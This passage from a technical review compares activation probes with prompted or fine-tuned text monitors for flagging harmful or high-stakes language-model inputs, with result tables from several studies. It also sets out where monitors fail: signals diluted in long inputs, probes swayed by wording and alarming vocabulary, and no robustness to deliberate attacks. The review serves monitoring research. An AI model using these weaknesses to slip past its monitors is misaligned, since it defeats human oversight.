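A conversation has many tokens, so a probe must combine their activations into one score. The simplest way is to average them. The attention probe instead learns two weight vectors, $\theta_v$ to score each token's activations $z_t$ and $\theta_q$ to decide how much each score counts:

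$$f = \sum_t a_t\, \theta_v^\top z_t, \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{\theta_q^\top z_t}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_q^\top z_j}}$$

It was only slightly better than the plain average. The table compares attention probes with language models that received instructions but no training for the task. The figures are AUROC, averaged over the six collections.

| Language model | Probe on its activations | The model as a text monitor |
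|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | not tested | 0.766 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.887 | 0.916 |
| Gemma 3 12B | not tested | 0.908 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.913 | 0.945 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.916 | 0.970 |

Elsewhere the paper gives lower averages for two of the text monitors, 0.877 for Llama 8B and 0.929 for Llama 70B. With either set of figures, the probe on Llama 70B at least matches the 8B text monitor but scores below the 70B one, by 0.013 with the lower figures and 0.054 with the higher ones. The 70B model can evidently infer more about the stakes when prompted than a probe extracts from one of its middle layers.

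The gap is easier to see at a strict threshold. When the monitors falsely flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best text monitor caught 55%. If 100 of 10,000 conversations were high-stakes, the probe would correctly flag 43 and the text monitor 55, and each would also raise 99 false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither is good enough to use alone where false alarms affect users.

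They recommend using a probe as a first filter. In their cascade, the probe scores every conversation, and a text monitor also scores those closest to the median, where the probe is least certain. The system then averages the two scores. With a fine-tuned Llama 8B as the second stage, running it on 40% of the conversations worked as well as running it on all of them. No cascade beat the prompted 70B monitor.

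Choosing cases near the median suits a test in which half the conversations are high-stakes. In ordinary traffic, where nearly all conversations are low-stakes, the median would fall among clearly harmless ones. McKenzie and colleagues do not recommend this rule for deployment, so a developer would need another way to choose the uncertain range.

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, found that some probes on GPT-4o did better than prompting. McKenzie and colleagues attribute the difference between this result and their own to their more carefully chosen prompts and the greater distance between their training and test data.

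### A probe with 5,377 parameters

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) reported a more favourable result for simple probes in *Beyond Linear Probes*. They trained their probes on about 87,000 harmful and harmless prompts from WildGuardMix and tested them on 1,700. The probes read the average activations at layer 40 of Gemma 3 27B. The table gives F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, in percent.

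| Monitor | Parameters | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 5,377 | 86.86 |
| Small neural network | 1,382,147 | 88.20 |
| Polynomial probe | 1,381,889 | 88.50 |
| GPT-4o mini | undisclosed | 86.63 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | undisclosed | 83.24 |
| o3-mini | undisclosed | 82.03 |
| Llama Guard 3 | about 8 billion | 76.85 |
| ShieldGemma | about 2.6 billion | 69.90 |

The linear probe has one weight for each of Gemma's 5,376 activations, plus an offset. It slightly outscored GPT-4o mini and came within 1.4 points of a neural network with 257 times as many parameters.

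However, the probes had a large advantage over the text monitors. They had trained on tens of thousands of prompts labelled by the same standard as the test set, while no text monitor had trained on this collection. Oldfield and colleagues note this and say they did little to optimise the instructions. Their comparison shows that a small classifier with plenty of suitable examples can beat a general-purpose monitor, but not how the two would compare with equal training.

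The comparison between probes is fairer, since all of them learned from the same data. The polynomial probe is the paper's own design and adds higher powers of weighted sums of the activations $z$ to the linear score:

$$s_n(z) = b + w^\top z + \sum_{k=2}^{n} \sum_{r=1}^{64} \lambda_r^{(k)} \big(u_r^{(k)\top} z\big)^k$$

With $n = 1$, the polynomial is the linear probe. Each further term lets the score depend on combinations of activations, up to $n = 5$ in the full version. Training fits one term at a time and leaves the earlier ones fixed, so a developer can stop after any term. The system accepts the linear part's answer if it is confident and otherwise computes the next term. This approach often matched the full polynomial while using only slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear probe.

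Choosing a better layer helped the linear probe almost as much as adding a million parameters. At layer 32 it scored 88.03%, compared with 88.49% for the neural network and 88.86% for the polynomial. Across four language models, each at the layer that did best in validation, the polynomial's lead over the linear probe ranged from 0.04 to 1.35 points. The lead was larger than average on some topics, reaching almost 10 points at layer 40 on prompts about private information or social stereotypes.

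The polynomial's extra parameters did not cause noticeably more overfitting. On a held-out part of the training set, the linear probe at layer 32 scored 97.83%, almost 10 points more than on the official test set. The polynomial's score dropped by a similar amount, from 98.34% on the held-out data to 88.86% on the test set. The binary classifier that failed in OD-test had far more weights and much less varied training data.

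### What a plain linear probe lacked in Gemini

The plain linear probe failed in a production system. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The task is difficult because legitimate security work involves many of the same questions. Most of their probes learned only from short inputs, since storing and loading activations for inputs of up to a million tokens takes a lot of resources.

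The table gives error rates in percent. The overall error also covers other tests, such as harmless security questions and multi-turn conversations, and gives most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic.

| Monitor | False alarms, short inputs | False alarms, long inputs | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.05 | 0.5 | 13.69 | 99.13 | 6.18 |
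| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.01 | 13.55 | 11.37 | 1.73 | 8.63 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 9.98 | 87.88 | 3.53 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 0.6 | 1.17 | 9.40 | 1.34 | 2.38 |
| Rolling attention probe | 0.7 | 1.23 | 8.58 | 3.03 | 2.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7 | 0.2 | 11.37 | 55.41 | 3.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.58 | 6.06 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 0.2 | 16.01 | 13.42 | 2.21 |

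On short attacks, the linear probe was only about 5 points worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash and better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. It generalized poorly from short inputs to long ones, because averaging over all tokens dilutes a signal that occurs in only a few of them. Using the highest running average instead solves that problem but causes more false positives, because a long harmless input has many more passages that could trigger the probe. This version flagged 13.55% of ordinary long inputs and 75.41% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

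The rolling attention probe is a compromise between the two. It works as follows:

1. Pass each token's activations through a small neural network.
2. Compute a value $v_j$ and a weight $\alpha_j$ for each token, using ten separate sets of learned weights.
3. Take the weighted average within every window of ten neighbouring tokens:

$$\bar v_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

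4. Use the highest window average as the score.

The probe missed 3.03% of long attacks without training on any long inputs. Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to search about 2,500 probe designs. The best design had an overall error of 2.53%. An ordinary attention probe trained on long inputs had an overall error of 2.38%, but training it took 22 times as much compute.

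Probes of the same design can also differ by chance, so Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points. Picking the probe that did best on validation data typically lowered the overall error by 0.3 percentage points. Changing the design lowered the error far more, from a typical 6.4% for the averaged linear probe to 2.5% for the best design. The new designs did better than the averaged linear probe in essentially every resampling.

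The paper states that one version of the rolling probe outperformed every text monitor, but in its results table that version beats only Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with an overall error of 2.50%. The probes came close to the two stronger monitors at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

Combining probes with a language model may work better than using either alone. A cascade that sent only the probe's uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars overlap. Google DeepMind used these findings when it added probes to the public version of Gemini. None of the monitors was robust to deliberate attacks, and Kramár and colleagues do not claim that better probes solve that problem.

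### Probes and text monitors with the same training data

In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) fine-tuned a text monitor, which Oldfield and colleagues had not done. They trained the monitor, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, on the same 20,000 labelled responses as their four probes. They also tested Qwen3Guard, a 4-billion-parameter safety model, without further training. The probes read layer 48 of Qwen2.5 32B, and the test used 829 responses that this model produced under known attacks.

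The table shows how well each monitor detected harmful responses once they were complete. Guan and colleagues set the thresholds to flag 5% of safe responses in a calibration sample.

| Monitor | AUROC | Harmful responses caught | Safe responses flagged | Operations per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average | 0.982 | 98.6% | 19.0% | 2.3 million |
| Probe, highest window average | 0.971 | 96.2% | 12.2% | 4.5 million |
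| Fine-tuned text monitor | 0.995 | 98.3% | 6.2% | 7.0 trillion |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 96.8% | 5.6% | 3.4 trillion |

With equal training data, the fine-tuned text monitor did better than the averaging probe. It scored 0.995 and ranked 0.5% of pairs wrongly, while the probe scored 0.982 and ranked 1.8% wrongly. At similar detection rates, the probe also flagged three times as many safe responses. Some of that difference is due to the thresholds, because the calibration sample contained only 51 safe responses, too few to set a 5% false-positive rate precisely.

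The ranking changed when the monitors had to raise an alarm while the response was still in progress. The window probe caught 91.3% of harmful responses and flagged 1.7% of safe ones. The fine-tuned text monitor caught 57.5% of harmful responses and flagged 16.3% of safe ones. Qwen3Guard, built for this purpose, caught 94.8% and flagged 5.8%. It typically raised its first alarm 3% of the way through a response, compared with 14% for the window probe. These figures do not show whether an alarm came before the harmful part.

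Guan and colleagues then tested the same monitors on responses from two other models, feeding the text through Qwen2.5 32B to obtain activations for the probes. The averaging probe's AUROC fell from 0.982 to 0.844 on one model and 0.784 on the other. The window probe, which had been slightly worse on the original model, scored higher on these two, at 0.962 and 0.887. The fine-tuned text monitor reached 0.968 and 0.955. The averaging probe had the highest AUROC of the probes on Qwen2.5 32B but was the worst of all six monitors on one of the new models. The probes also lose their compute advantage in this setup, since each response needs a full pass through a 32-billion-parameter model.

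### Sparse-autoencoder features

Researchers can also train a probe on a sparse autoencoder's features, many of which people can interpret, instead of on the raw activations. This more elaborate method might help when examples are scarce, because a concept such as "weapon" could correspond to one feature instead of a pattern across thousands of activations.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding classifiers based on sparse autoencoders improves results on more than a hundred binary classification tasks. They focused on conditions where interpretable features should help most: few examples, unequal classes, wrong labels, and a shift between training and test data. For each task, they used validation data to choose the best method, first from ordinary classifiers such as logistic regression on raw activations, then from the same set plus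 autoencoder-based classifiers.

The additional classifiers did better on some tasks but gave no consistent improvement. The autoencoders also helped the researchers find mislabelled data and misleading correlations, but simple methods on raw activations could do much the same. Similarly, Johnston and colleagues found that their autoencoder did no better than Mahalanobis distance when they fitted detectors only to normal inputs. Autoencoder features may still be worth using if someone needs to understand why a probe raised an alarm.

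### Near-perfect on familiar data

The most serious criticism of probes concerns what they learn. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained SVMs on the activations of a prompt's last token. In one experiment, the harmless examples came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones from BeaverTailsEval. The table gives accuracy in percent, first on held-out prompts from these two sets and then on three new sets. Dolly contains only harmless prompts, and the last two sets contain only harmful ones.

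| Language model | Familiar data | Dolly | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.6 | 84.6 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100.0 | 79.2 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.6 | 85.6 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.2 | 81.4 | 10.5 | 12.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 99.6 | 87.6 | 21.0 | 36.2 |

The probes missed most harmful prompts from the new sets. When Wang and colleagues used ForbiddenQuestions for the harmful training examples instead, the probe on Llama 70B was 99.4% accurate on familiar data but caught only 0.4% of the prompts in AdvBench. The binary classifier in OD-test failed in the same way.

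The choice of training sets may explain much of this result. Alpaca consists of instructions, while ForbiddenQuestions, as its name suggests, consists of questions. A probe could separate the two by grammar alone and would then treat AdvBench's commands as harmless. The figures measure accuracy at a fixed threshold, not whether the probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones.

Wang and colleagues looked for such surface cues in four experiments.

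- **Word counts:** A naive Bayes classifier, which uses only how often words and short phrases occur, was 84% to 100% accurate on familiar data. Most of its scores were above 95%.
- **Harmless substitutes:** GPT-4o replaced the harmful part of each prompt but kept its structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these prompts correctly, which means that they flagged most of them as harmful.
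- **New wording:** GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless substitutes. For AdvBench, accuracy rose from 24.4% to 82.7% with Gemma 4B and from 20.6% to 96.0% with Llama 8B.
- **Alarming words:** On harmless questions with violent vocabulary, such as how to "kill" a computer process, the probes raised false alarms 40% to 80% of the time.

The second experiment is the strongest evidence, because a classifier that recognised harm would accept a question about bread even if it had the same form as a harmful question. The word-count result is weaker because it shows only that a classifier could pass the familiar test without understanding the prompts. It doesn't show that the probes passed that way. The third experiment contained only harmless prompts, so a probe that accepted everything would have scored 100%.

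McKenzie and colleagues provide some contrary evidence. They trained a word-frequency classifier on the same synthetic examples as their attention probe, and it did much worse on the six new collections, so the probe had learned something that carried over better than vocabulary. Single words could still affect the probe's ratings. It rated a message about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, and its rating changed when the researchers removed the word "emergency".

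Deception is harder to label than a harmful request because it depends on what the model believes. Evidence is mixed on how well probes for truthfulness and deception generalise. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2024) found that an earlier study's truthfulness probes failed simple tests of generalisation, while *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) reported reliable detection of deception across varied datasets.

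### Whether larger models or better training data help

One explanation for these failures is that the probes learned from too little data, and the results on HarmBench strongly support it. Wang and colleagues' probes on Gemma 3 27B caught 16.5% of HarmBench's prompts after training with BeaverTailsEval and none after training with ForbiddenQuestions. A linear probe that Oldfield and colleagues trained on the same model with WildGuardMix caught 99.0%.

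The two experiments also used different activations. Oldfield and colleagues averaged them over all tokens at layer 40, whereas Wang and colleagues used the last token of the final layer. McKenzie and colleagues found that last-token probes did consistently worse than probes on averaged activations, so the design probably explains part of the difference in results. It is unlikely to explain all of the difference, because WildGuardMix is large and includes many kinds of harmful and harmless prompts, so a probe trained on it cannot rely on one difference in style between two collections.

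A few examples from the intended setting also improve probes. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on synthetic data, then continued training them on conversations from the collections they would be tested on. Adding 32 conversations improved the results, and with more the probes overtook the prompted 70B monitor. Even with 256 conversations, these probes stayed ahead of probes trained only on the new conversations. The text monitors received no such examples, so the comparison does not show which kind of monitor would gain more from them.

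The evidence that larger language models help is mixed. McKenzie and colleagues' probes improved from 0.887 on Llama 8B to 0.916 on Llama 70B, and Oldfield and colleagues' best F1 on WildGuardMix rose from 84.26% with a 1-billion-parameter Llama to 85.79% with an 8-billion-parameter one. These gains are small for such large differences in size. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the larger Gemma and Llama models did worse than the smaller ones on both new sets of harmful prompts, although the largest Qwen did better than the smallest. More capable models may represent harm more clearly, but they also represent style and topic, and a probe can learn those instead of harm if its harmful and harmless training examples are poorly matched.

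Oldfield and colleagues tested their probes, trained on WildGuardMix, on ToxicChat, a set of real prompts of which about 7% are toxic. The linear probe's F1 fell to 46.27%, mostly because toxic prompts are so rare in ToxicChat. The probe caught 78.7% of the toxic prompts and wrongly flagged 12.5% of the others. With the same error rates, its F1 would have been about 82% if half the prompts had been toxic.

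Some of the remaining errors are disagreements about policy. ToxicChat labels a request for bikini wallpapers as harmless, but the more complex probes flagged it. On a set OpenAI labelled for content moderation, the linear probe flagged 32.6% of the texts labelled acceptable, and the polynomial probe flagged 32.0%. The more complex classifier hardly helped because both probes had learned WildGuardMix's labelling standard.
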